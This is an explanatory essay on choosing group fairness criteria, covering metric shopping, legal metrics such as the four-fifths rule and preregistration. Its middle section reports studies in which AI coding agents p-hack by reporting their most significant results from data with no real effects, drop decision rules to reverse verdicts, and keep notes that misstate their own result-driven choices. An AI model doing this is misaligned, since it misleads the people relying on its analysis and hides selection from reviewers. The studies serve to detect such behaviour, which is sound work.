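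Another design doesn't let the agent choose the metric. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The user supplies the metric, and the agent keeps a code change only if it improves that metric. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system whose agent could change the training settings but not the evaluation criteria. This prevents the agent from switching metrics after a bad result, but the agent also never questioned whether the metric was suitable. The user can still rerun the agent with several different metrics.

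The closest work on group fairness follows this design. *FairAgent* (2025) presents an LLM-based agent that trains models to meet a fairness target. Its developers tested it on demographic parity and equalised odds with a threshold of 0.05, but they chose the criterion themselves. They note that a user can switch to another by changing the metric in the code. *AgentFairBench* (2026) examines whether agents discriminate in decisions such as loan approvals, not which criterion they use to report on a model. No published experiment appears to have let a research agent choose among group fairness criteria and then checked whether its choice depended on the results.

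LLMs shift between ideas of fairness in a simpler setting. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) studied how models judge divisions of goods among several people. When three reasoning models knew only their own share, they relied mainly, in 75% to 100% of cases, on whether they had received at least an equal part of the total value. When they could see everyone's share, their criterion depended partly on how the researchers framed the question. This resembles the order effect in Agent Laboratory, but dividing goods involves no base rates or error rates, so the study cannot show whether an agent would abandon equalised odds after a model failed to meet that criterion.

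## What research agents report when asked for a favourable result

Luo and colleagues gave their research agents a task without asking for any particular result. A user can also ask for one, such as evidence that a lending model treats two groups fairly. Three studies from 2026 tested how LLMs respond to such requests when they analyse data. None concerned group fairness. Their questions came from economics, sociology and management research, where people usually want a statistically significant effect.

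An instruction can change an agent's analysis, meaning the data, variables and models it uses, and therefore the numbers it gets. It can also change only the verdict that the agent draws from those numbers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, call the analysis the design layer and the conclusion the verdict layer. For example, an agent testing the lender's Model 1 for equalised odds changes the analysis if it switches to predictive parity. Reporting the 15-point gap in false positive rates but still concluding that the model is fair would change only the verdict.

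### The same estimates with the opposite verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues tested two coding agents, LLM-based systems that write and run their own code. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.5), had to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier study, 73 teams of human researchers had analysed the same survey data and reached estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent completed 20 independent runs, from research design to written conclusion, without human help.

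With a neutral prompt, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates (about 53 per run) and Codex produced 359 (about 18 per run). Most were indistinguishable from zero (77% for Claude Code and 61% for Codex), as were most of the human teams' estimates. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of its runs.

The researchers then tried two kinds of pressure, one of which was a prompt that gave each agent the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration. Both agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed the same. Among the human teams, by contrast, views on immigration had been associated with both the choice of model and the conclusion.

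The other prompt told the agent to select results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs (90%), up from two of 20, although the distribution of its estimates was essentially unchanged. This increase is far too large to be chance. The reversal occurred in only one of the two agents, so it is not a general property of coding agents.

Claude Code reached the new verdict through what Alizadeh and colleagues call "rule omission rather than rule softening". A decision rule specifies which pattern of estimates counts as support, such as at least four of six being negative and significant. An agent could soften this rule by requiring only two of six, or omit it and base its conclusion on whichever estimates it likes. In the neutral runs, about 19% of Claude Code's estimates were negative and significant, or around ten in a typical run. At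 that rate, the estimates would rarely satisfy a four-of-six rule, but an agent with no rule could cite those ten as supporting evidence.

An omitted rule is harder to catch than a softened one because readers have to notice for themselves that it is missing. Recalculating every estimate would reveal nothing wrong. Human researchers have a similar problem. Across the 73 teams, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

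### Significant findings in data with no effects

The immigration question has no agreed answer, so it is hard to call any one verdict wrong. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by simulating 100 randomised trials of an invented employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. Every effect of the programme was exactly zero. A codebook fixed the basic statistical method, but the agent could still choose among nine outcomes measured at two dates, look at subgroups of participants and add control variables.

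The prompt said that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". It did not ask for a significant result, and it told the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. An analysis fixed in advance would come out significant, with a p-value of 0.05 or less, in about 5% of such datasets. The four agents did so far more often:

| | GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
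|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable reports | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Led with a significant result | 97 (98%) | 88 (88%) | 74 (74%) | 52 (54%) |
| *Among those significant reports:* | | | | |
| Median number of tests the agent said it ran | 90 | 312 | 342 | 378 |
| Corrected the finding for multiple tests | 58% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | 7% | 25% | 7% | 10% |
| Said in the opening that the finding fails | 1% | 18% | 65% | 54% |

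The false findings came from the choice of which analysis to report, not from faulty calculations. When the researchers ran Luna's analysis programs on new simulated data with no effects, the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time.

If the 18 combinations of outcome and date were independent, an agent that tested each one once would find at least one significant result in 60% of datasets. With 90 independent tests, the figure would be 99%. Luna's 98% is therefore close to what an agent would get by always reporting its smallest p-value. The other three agents said they had run over 300 tests but led with a significant result less often than Luna, so they probably passed over some significant results they found.

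Simulated data might provoke unusual behaviour, so the researchers also used data from three published economics studies. They either reassigned the treatment at random or invented one, so that it could have no effect. Luna led with a significant result in 99 of 102 datasets. All of these tasks included a request for a compelling finding, so they cannot show how much of the selection the agents would have done without it.

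### A strong result or the answer the client wants

A user may want a particular answer, such as that immigration is harmless, or a strong result of any kind. Newer agents seem to respond differently to these two wishes. Miao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 personas with views for or against immigration and found that its results tended to match the persona. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

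This agrees with what Alizadeh and colleagues found for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The disagreement with Miao and colleagues is therefore more likely to come from a change in the models than from a mistake in either study, especially since the older model behaved the same way when a second team tested it.

Luna still selected strong results when it ignored the client's politics. In another test, the prompt came from a researcher who worked with pro-immigration groups and wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding" at a policy meeting. Luna estimated the effect of immigration on support for six kinds of welfare policy, and all six estimates were negative. It led with support for the unemployed because that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate", although the client was trying to rebut the claim that immigration reduces support for welfare. In 20 reruns on the full data, 13 led with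 the same analysis. With a version of the prompt written for an anti-immigration group, 11 of 20 runs did.

Luna's notes from this task are also an unreliable record of what it was doing. After its first regression, it wrote that looking at the other outcomes was a "breadth check" and not a decision driven by results, but it then chose among those outcomes based on their results.

Another task used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, which covered 410 fast-food restaurants. The prompt was more direct, asking the agent to select "the most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. The agent could measure employment in several ways and choose whether to adjust for restaurant chain. Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants, which let them compare its choices when the same option looked strong and when it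 looked weak. It chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result.

When another measure gave a stronger result, Luna still chose full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers 39% of the time, so it did not follow significance alone. A stronger AI model judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses to be free of major methodological errors, and the figure rose to 99.5% after another model checked those judgements. A reviewer who looks for mistakes in one report at a time would therefore miss the selection.

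Claude Sonnet 5.5 openly declined to lead with the most compelling finding in 97% of its runs on the restaurant data. Luna declined in 3 of 3,000 runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. On the full data, Sonnet wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It chose the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the data favoured it. Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its runs, so it might have been following the published analysis from memory. Disguising the variable names, scales and dates barely changed the result, although Sonnet still named the study in 11% of those runs.

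But the same model led with a significant result in 74 of the 100 trials in which nothing had an effect. The wording may explain the difference. A request for the most statistically compelling finding sounds like a request to p-hack, while a request for a compelling, defensible finding sounds like ordinary research. The restaurant question also has one obvious outcome, employment, whereas the trials offered 18 combinations of outcome and date. The comparison doesn't show which of these two differences mattered.

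These results can be consistent with the finding that pressure left the estimates unchanged, because Alizadeh and colleagues looked at every estimate an agent produced, while Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one it put first. An agent that estimates 53 models and puts the most striking estimate first can produce the same 53 numbers as an agent under no pressure. Evaluators who want to detect selection therefore need to see both the full set of results and which one the agent put first.

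### Why the agents' own corrections did not repair the p-values

The agents often recognised that they had run many tests. In the zero-effect trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing without being told to, but mostly in the body of the report. At most a quarter of the significant reports gave the corrected p-value in the opening, and the agents never returned it as the p-value for their chosen finding.

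The prompt explains part of this. Agents had to write a program that would rerun only the chosen analysis, not the search, and output its p-value, so an agent that followed the instructions had little room to return a corrected figure. Sonnet and Opus also wrote in the opening of more than half of their significant reports that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive correction. A person reading those reports would have been warned, but software that collected only the p-values would have recorded a discovery. Luna gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening of 85% of its significant reports.

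Moving the corrected p-value to the first line would not have been enough, because the Bonferroni correction and the slightly less strict Holm correction assume that the analyst fixed the list of possible tests before seeing the data. The agents instead counted the tests they ran, and that number depended on what the data had shown them. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 tests and used the Holm correction to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194. When the researchers shuffled which restaurants had faced the wage increase, the count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

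Sol's list of 26 tests was also incomplete. In 25% to 36% of its runs on subsets, Sol chose an analysis that was not on the list. A valid Bonferroni correction would have to cover all 129 distinct analyses that Gunsilius and colleagues counted across the runs. Correcting for the 26 listed tests is enough to make the finding non-significant, and correcting for 38 raises a p-value of 0.027 to 1.

Even a complete list would protect the reader only on average. Suppose an agent normally reports analysis A but switches to analysis B whenever B's p-value is below 0.001. Correcting for two tests doubles B's p-value, which leaves it below 0.002. If B has no real effect, every report of B is a false positive, and the correction removes none of them. It guarantees that such reports are rare among all the reports the agent might write, but that is little help to someone reading a report of B. Gunsilius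 and colleagues propose rerunning the agent to estimate how much its choice of a given analysis depends on the result, and then correcting for that dependence.

The agents' corrections also discarded real effects, and the agents applied them inconsistently. In 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. It declared the effect significant in 30 of the 49 trials. Some uncorrected runs kept findings with p-values in the same range as those that other runs rejected, so the verdict on nearly the same evidence depended on whether Sol happened to apply a correction.

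### Do more capable models shift more?

Allen and Peterson (2026) asked in *Intelligence Without Integrity* whether better models are safer in this respect. They define intelligence as the ability to reach correct conclusions from data, and integrity as keeping the same conclusion when only an irrelevant cue changes, such as a hint about which result would be welcome. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger that affected 18 of them. They built the true effects into the data, so they could check whether a hint moved a model away from the right answer.

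Allen and Peterson tested 14 models and found that those most likely to be right under a neutral prompt often shifted most under a motivated one. They suggest that the same abilities may cause both. An analyst who sees more defensible ways to do an analysis has more ways to reach a wanted result, and one who reads context well is better at guessing what the user wants. Training models on human ratings may add to this if raters prefer answers that match their expectations. Allen and Peterson also give the opposing argument, that a capable analyst should be better at recognising and ignoring irrelevant cues.

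Arithmetic can explain part of any such pattern, because a model that is right 90% of the time has more correct conclusions to lose than one that is right 30% of the time.

The later evidence from Gunsilius and colleagues is mixed on whether stronger models select favourable results more often. In the zero-effect trials, the stronger model from each company led with a significant result less often than the weaker one (88% for Sol against 98% for Luna, and 54% for Opus against 74% for Sonnet). But on the restaurant data, the two stronger GPT models selected by results at least as much as Luna did. These comparisons involve very few models, and they measure how often an agent selects strong results, not how far its conclusion moves when someone adds a hint. A capability ranking therefore cannot replace testing the specific agent on the kind of request in question.

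### What may carry over to fairness reports

None of these studies asked an agent to assess a model's fairness, so what follows is inference. The agents in the zero-effect trials were also looking for something to report, whereas a developer usually hopes to find no gap.

Vague pressure could therefore work against the developer. If a lender asked Luna for one compelling finding about Model 1, the agent might well lead with the 30-point gap in selection rates rather than the equal precision, just as it gave the pro-immigration client a negative estimate. The same request from a critic of the lender would produce the finding the critic wanted. A developer who wants a small gap would probably have to ask for that explicitly, for instance by telling the agent to show that the model meets a recognised fairness standard.

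It is unclear whether an agent that refuses to p-hack would also refuse to look for a fairness criterion that the model satisfies. Sonnet's refusal on the restaurant data suggests that it recognises the search for the smallest p-value as bad practice. But the fairness request has none of the familiar warning signs, and every criterion the agent might pick has respectable defenders.

A changed verdict would be easy to overlook in a fairness report. Suppose the lender's plan calls a model fair only if the gaps in true and false positive rates are both within 5 points. Model 1's gaps are 0 and 15 points, so it fails. An agent told to support the model could print both gaps correctly, leave out the rule, and conclude from the equal true positive rates and equal precision that the evidence favours fairness. To catch this, an evaluator has to find the planned rule, apply it to the printed numbers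 and compare the result with the agent's conclusion.

The agents' habit of correcting for multiple tests could also help the developer, because these corrections can hide a real gap, as they did when the lender tested five criteria on a small sample. Sol reported a median of 312 tests. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests would make Model 1's 15-point gap in false positive rates statistically insignificant, even with 200 applicants per group.

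## Reasons and legal rules for naming a criterion in advance

To commit to a fairness criterion before testing a model, a developer needs a basis for the choice other than the scores. The developer can reason from how the decisions will affect people, or follow a law that names the metric. Reasoning from effects allows the developer to choose a criterion that suits the decision, but a developer who wants a particular criterion can often find reasons for it. A metric set by law leaves less room for this, but it may not suit the decision.

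### Questions to answer before testing

Take two invented cases. One is the lender from the earlier sections, which also uses its model's scores to set interest rates. The other is a welfare agency whose model picks benefit claimants to investigate for fraud, and which stops their payments during the investigation. Its claimants live in two districts, North and South. The answers below favour different criteria in the two cases:

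| Question | Lender | Welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| What follows from selection, and whom do mistakes harm? | A loan. Refusals harm people who would repay: equal opportunity | An investigation. It harms honest claimants: equal false positive rates |
| Are the recorded outcomes trustworthy? | Mostly, so error rates are usable | No, because past investigations were uneven: demographic parity |
| Does anyone read the score as a probability? | Yes, to set interest rates: calibration within groups | No, the agency investigates the highest scorers |
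| Should the decisions offset the difference in base rates? | Only if a loan helps people who cannot repay it: demographic parity | The recorded difference may not be real: demographic parity |

The lender could therefore name equal opportunity for its approvals and calibration for its scores. The agency would start with demographic parity and switch to comparing false positive rates once it had better records.

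The lender's answer about harm is open to dispute, because *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* treats a loan as harmful to an applicant who will default on it. On that view, Model 1's higher false positive rate in group A harms that group. A lender that counts only wrongful refusals as harm should require equal opportunity, which Model 1 passes, but one that also counts harmful loans should require equalised odds, which Model 1 fails.

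The agency's records show why the reliability of the outcome data can matter more than the type of error. Suppose that each district has 10,000 claimants, of whom 400 commit fraud. The agency investigated a random half of the claimants in North but only a quarter in South, so it has 200 frauds on record in North and 100 in South, and it counts everyone else as honest. A model trained on these records flags 300 people in North and 150 in South, and half of those flagged in each district have a fraud on record.

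According to the records, this model meets equal opportunity (150 of 200 and 75 of 100) and predictive parity (50% in both districts). But claimants in North are twice as likely to be investigated, though they commit fraud no more often. Demographic parity reveals this disparity because it doesn't depend on the records. The agency should set its tolerance as a ratio, because selection rates of 3% and 1.5% differ by only 1.5 percentage points even though one is double the other.

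Courts have faced the same difficulty with arrest statistics. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, recalls a 1976 case in which Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law by noting that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures, because police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. A lender's records can have a similar flaw if its clerks are more lenient with men who miss a repayment deadline.

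Evaluators usually cannot tell from the data whether a difference in base rates is real. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested this with records of about 130,000 US citizens, which they treated as the truth. They added bias to the data, for instance by requiring a score of 0.7 for a positive label for Black people and 0.3 for white people. They then trained models on the data and calculated six fairness metrics.

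When the true rates differed between the groups, all six metrics indicated substantial bias even when none had been added, and most barely changed when the labels were biased. Hinnefeld and colleagues conclude that analysts need an expectation about the true rates before they can choose a metric or interpret it. That expectation has to come from outside the dataset, so the developer loses little by settling it before the test. For example, the agency could investigate a random sample of claimants in both districts.

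Even a real difference in base rates may result from injustice, but that is not always a reason to use demographic parity. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* accepts demographic parity where selection benefits everyone selected, as a job interview does for qualified applicants, but gives preventive treatment with severe side effects as a counterexample. If one group gets a disease more often because it lacks access to good food, treating equal shares of both groups would leave more of that group's sick members untreated. Loans are more like the treatment than the interview, because the benefit depends on whether the applicant can repay.

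### Calibration or error rates?

These questions assume that different criteria suit different cases. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that of eleven standard criteria, only calibration within groups could be something every fair algorithm must satisfy. His argument relies on an imaginary case where nobody could reasonably allege unfairness.

Each person in a population receives a random coin, labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm must predict whose coins will land heads. It uses each coin's label as the score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to predict as accurately.

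In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply, half of each room gets heads, and the algorithm's results are:

| Rate | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
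| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated and the base rates are equal, but the algorithm fails demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity because room A has more clear-cut cases. Hedden infers that none of the criteria it fails can be necessary for fairness.

Hedden thinks calibration, the one criterion his example does not rule out, is probably not sufficient for fairness. He also allows that failing one of the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness. His argument is about predictions, and he accepts that people can use fair predictions to make unfair decisions. A lender could therefore agree with him about its scores and still need a criterion for its approvals.

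A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine learning systems in use. The labels in Hedden's example give each person's true probability, while a lender's model has to estimate it from incomplete information, and that information may be worse for one group. *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) describes one case where a failure of calibration is unfair and another where it is not, depending on how the quality of the scores affects people's interests. People also belong to several groups at once, so a score calibrated separately by race and by sex can still mean different things for Black women and white women.

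Hellman thinks calibration and predictive parity are the wrong measures of fairness because they help a judge or lender decide what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat that person. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups.

In her example, about three-quarters of a disease test's positive results are correct for each of two groups, Greens and Blues. But the test wrongly gives 59% of healthy Greens a positive result and misses only 9% of sick Greens, while it wrongly gives 8% of healthy Blues a positive result and misses 58% of sick Blues. The ratio of the first error rate to the second is 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues, so the test's errors tend to label Greens as sick and Blues as healthy.

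Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, though she does not claim that the ratios are themselves unfair. For Model 1, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. That difference would justify a closer look even though the model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity.

The coin example also has unequal ratios, 3 in room A and 1 in room B, which shows that the warning can be a false alarm when one group has more clear-cut cases. The example does not refute Hellman because, as Hedden acknowledges, she never made equal ratios a requirement.

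Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* extends this approach to all the criteria. He argues that none is necessary or sufficient for fairness, and that whether passing or failing one counts as evidence depends on what people know about the case. This view fits well with committing to a criterion in advance, because the developer has to explain beforehand why a failure would matter.

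Fleisher also notes that ordinary training often produces scores calibrated by group. A developer who cites Hedden and commits to calibration may therefore be choosing a test that most competent models would pass. The choice would be principled and made in advance, but readers would learn little from a pass.

### Decision trees and how to steer them

Rodolfa and colleagues turned questions like these into a decision tree called the Fairness Tree, which they present alongside the audit tool Aequitas. Its main split is between punitive and assistive decisions. For programmes that can help only a small share of the people in need, they suggest comparing true positive rates, because false negative rates will be close to 100% for every group.

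Ruf and Detyniecki's *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) presents another decision tree, the Fairness Compass. Its questions include whether a policy already calls for equal representation, whether reliable outcome data are available, and which errors matter most. The answers also serve as a record of why the developer chose the criterion.

A developer who already knows the scores can work backwards through either tree. For example, the lender could reasonably call its loans assistive, which leads to false negative rates and a pass for Model 1. It could also reasonably say that its main concern is to protect people from unaffordable debt. False positives would then matter more, and Model 1 would fail.

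Even an honest answer may not determine which criterion to use. For punitive decisions, Rodolfa and colleagues discuss both the share of punished people who are innocent and the share of innocent people who are punished. In their example, group A has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are in jail, including 10 who are innocent. The 900 who are not in jail are all guilty. Group B has 3,000 people, of whom 300 are in jail, including 30 who are innocent. The 2,700 who are not in jail are all innocent.

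In both groups, 10% of the people in jail are innocent, so precision is equal. But the false positive rate is 100% in A and 1.1% in B. Northpointe relied on precision and ProPublica on false positive rates, so both could have followed the punitive branch and still disagreed about COMPAS.

Rodolfa and colleagues also advise teams to explore different metrics on preliminary results, because people find it hard to agree on a definition of fairness in the abstract. This is sensible, but it shows the developer which criteria the model passes, which is the information needed for metric shopping. It would be safer to use results from the process that the new model will replace. These would show the trade-offs without revealing which criteria the new model passes, although a model similar to the old process might well pass the same ones.

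It also helps if someone other than the developer answers the questions. Applicants, claimants and caseworkers often know more about the harm that errors cause, and they have less to gain if the system passes. They may still disagree, in which case someone will have to decide.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal metric is the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. It is a form of demographic parity with a fixed tolerance, a selection-rate ratio of 0.80. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give these examples:

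| Selection rates | Ratio | Difference | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 67% | 0.74 | 23 points | Yes |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 17 points | No |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.5 points | Yes |

Raghavan and Kim doubt that the very selective employer in the last row is a greater threat to equal opportunity than the one above it, because its practice affects far fewer Black applicants. The ratio also does not account for sample size. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, its ratio is 0.67, which suggests a disadvantage for women. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the finding. Even with 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

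The four-fifths rule has limited legal force. The agencies that wrote the guidelines called it a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine. The Supreme Court made the same point in 1988, and courts generally give more weight to statistical significance. The ratio alone does not determine whether an employer discriminated unlawfully, whichever side of four-fifths it falls on. Even if a plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary.

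The 80% figure has no scientific basis. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California guidance from 1972 and found no official explanation for the number. By one account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a check that officials could apply without statistical tests, which were then much harder to run.

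Watkins and Chen mainly object that computer scientists turned this screening device into a general fairness metric, named it "disparate impact" after the whole body of law, and built it into software. US fair-lending regulations, for instance, do not mention the four-fifths rule. If the lender reported that Model 1 had failed the rule, the result would describe a real gap in selection rates, but it would not be a legal finding, and passing would not be a legal defence.

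Raghavan and Kim add that a test meant for examining past decisions works differently when developers use it as a target. They describe firms that test a hiring model, remove the data that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A model that picks people at random also passes, and a firm can choose a cut-off score at which selection rates happen to match, even if one group ranks far lower and loses out when a recruiter reads the list from the top.

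They still see a use for such tests, which don't require trustworthy outcome data and encourage firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. But firms usually have outcome data during development. Raghavan and Kim want audits at that stage to cover more than selection rates, such as whether scores mean the same thing in each group and whether the model is less accurate for some groups.

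### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City went further by requiring employers to publish a specific metric, the impact ratio. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The published summary of the audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

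If a tool selects candidates, the impact ratio is the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

An impact ratio based on the median can hide differences among the top candidates. Suppose two groups of equal size each have half of their members above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of candidates, and these include 15% of one group but 5% of the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

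The law requires employers to report the impact ratio, so they cannot report equal opportunity instead, but it sets no minimum ratio and leaves them other choices. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may use test data if there are too few real applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does.

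The employer's choice about whether the law applies to its tool may matter most. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit may have decided that the law did not apply. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The paper suggests that this may reflect employers' discretion, since a firm with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool is outside the law.

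Enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A mandatory metric does little to prevent selective reporting if employers with poor results can avoid publishing them.

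### Laws that leave the metric open

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them. It does not specify a group fairness criterion. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI, describes several criteria, including demographic parity and equalised odds, without prescribing one. Providers can therefore choose a criterion because it fits their system or because the system already passes it.

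In April 2025, a US executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, then stopped examining them for disparate impact. But Congress wrote the employment rule into the Civil Rights Act, so an executive order cannot repeal it, and workers can sue even if the agencies do not. Still, with less federal scrutiny, companies have more freedom to decide how they measure disparities.

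Prescribing one metric everywhere would remove the freedom to choose among metrics, but it could also lead lenders to use more harmful models. Suppose that a law applied the four-fifths rule to loans. Model 1 would fail with a ratio of 0.40, and the lender could comply by switching to Model 5, which approves half of each group. In group B, Model 5 would give loans to 30 more people who would repay and 270 more who would default. If unaffordable loans harm borrowers, the switch would harm many more people in the group the law was meant to help.

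The same rule would work well for the welfare agency because it would expose the two-to-one gap in investigations, which equal opportunity and predictive parity do not measure. A metric set by law is most useful where officials have good reason to distrust recorded outcomes or the people choosing the criterion. In other cases, a law could require developers to report selection rates as a minimum, and to name and justify a further criterion before testing. The lender would then have to publish its 30-point gap whichever criterion it preferred.

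## Registering the criterion before the test

A lender that names equal opportunity before testing its model could still switch to another criterion afterwards without telling anyone. Preregistration makes such a switch visible, because the developer files a dated, unalterable description of the analysis before anyone can know the results. The practice is common in experimental psychology, medicine and economics. Meding and Hagendorff recommend it as a long-term remedy for fairness hacking, because it makes developers consider a metric's problems before they build a model.

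### What the registration has to fix

A developer who has named the criterion can still choose the groups, test data, threshold and definition of the outcome. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the last of these choices with a study of social media posts. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten re-posts were right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. Predictions of the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both could publish the first result as a success and discard the second.

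A fairness test needs at least nine entries. The lender might register the following:

| Entry | What the lender registers |
|---|---|
| Formula | Equal opportunity: the true positive rate in A minus the true positive rate in B |
| Groups | A and B, undivided, with nobody left out |
| Outcome label | The borrower repays in full within 12 months |
| Threshold | The cut-off score filed with each model |
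| Tolerance | 5 percentage points in either direction |
| Dataset | The next 4,000 applicants from each group, who all receive a small test loan whatever their score |
| Uncertainty method | The whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie within the tolerance |
| Consequence of failure | The lender publishes the result and does not use the model |
| Amendments | Each change carries a date and a reason, and the lender still reports the result of the original plan |

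The lender makes the test loans because a true positive rate depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The loans would be expensive, since 5,200 of the 8,000 borrowers would default at the base rates in the example. Repayment of a small loan may also be a poor guide to repayment of a large one. A lender that could not afford the test loans would have to register how it will estimate the missing outcomes, or choose a criterion that needs only the outcomes of approved applicants, such as predictive parity.

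The tolerance determines how large the sample must be. With 1,000 applicants per group, the interval for Model 1 would extend about 5.5 points in each direction, so the model would fail even if the measured gap were zero. With 4,000 per group, a model whose true positive rate is 80% in both groups has about an 82% chance of passing.

Suppose that the lender files Models 1, 2 and 3, and that the test reproduces the rates in the earlier tables exactly:

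| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 32% / 80% |
| Gap (points) | 0 | 0 | −48 |
| 90% interval | −2.8 to 2.8 | −2.8 to 2.8 | −50.9 to −45.1 |
| Registered result | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The lender can no longer defend Model 3 by pointing out that it meets demographic parity. But Model 1 passes despite its 30-point gap in selection rates, because the registration does not cover selection rates. The registered groups matter just as much. If the lender had registered B1 and B2 separately, Model 1 would have failed, since it approves 80% of would-be repayers in A and only 50% in B2.

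Because two models pass, the lender should also register how it will choose between them, for instance by taking the one with fewer defaults. The registration should limit how many models the lender can file. A model whose true gap is exactly 5 points has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a lender files ten such models and their results are independent, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one passes.

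### What makes the commitment binding

Someone other than the lender has to keep the registration and record when it arrived, because the lender could edit its own file. Hofman and colleagues point to two public registries, OSF and AsPredicted, which issue a time-stamped document for each plan. Researchers can keep these documents private at first, so the lender could file five plans, each naming a different criterion, and publish only the one its model satisfied. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes plans public after an embargo. A regulator that kept the registrations could also publish how many plans each developer had filed.

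Neither a timestamp nor an independent custodian helps if the developer already knows the results. Registering the criterion before anyone knows the results is the hardest condition to meet in a fairness test, because the lender usually has a finished model and a file of old loans. It can calculate every criterion in seconds, see that Model 1 passes predictive parity, and register predictive parity the same afternoon. The timestamp then proves that the lender registered its plan before the report, but not before it saw the scores.

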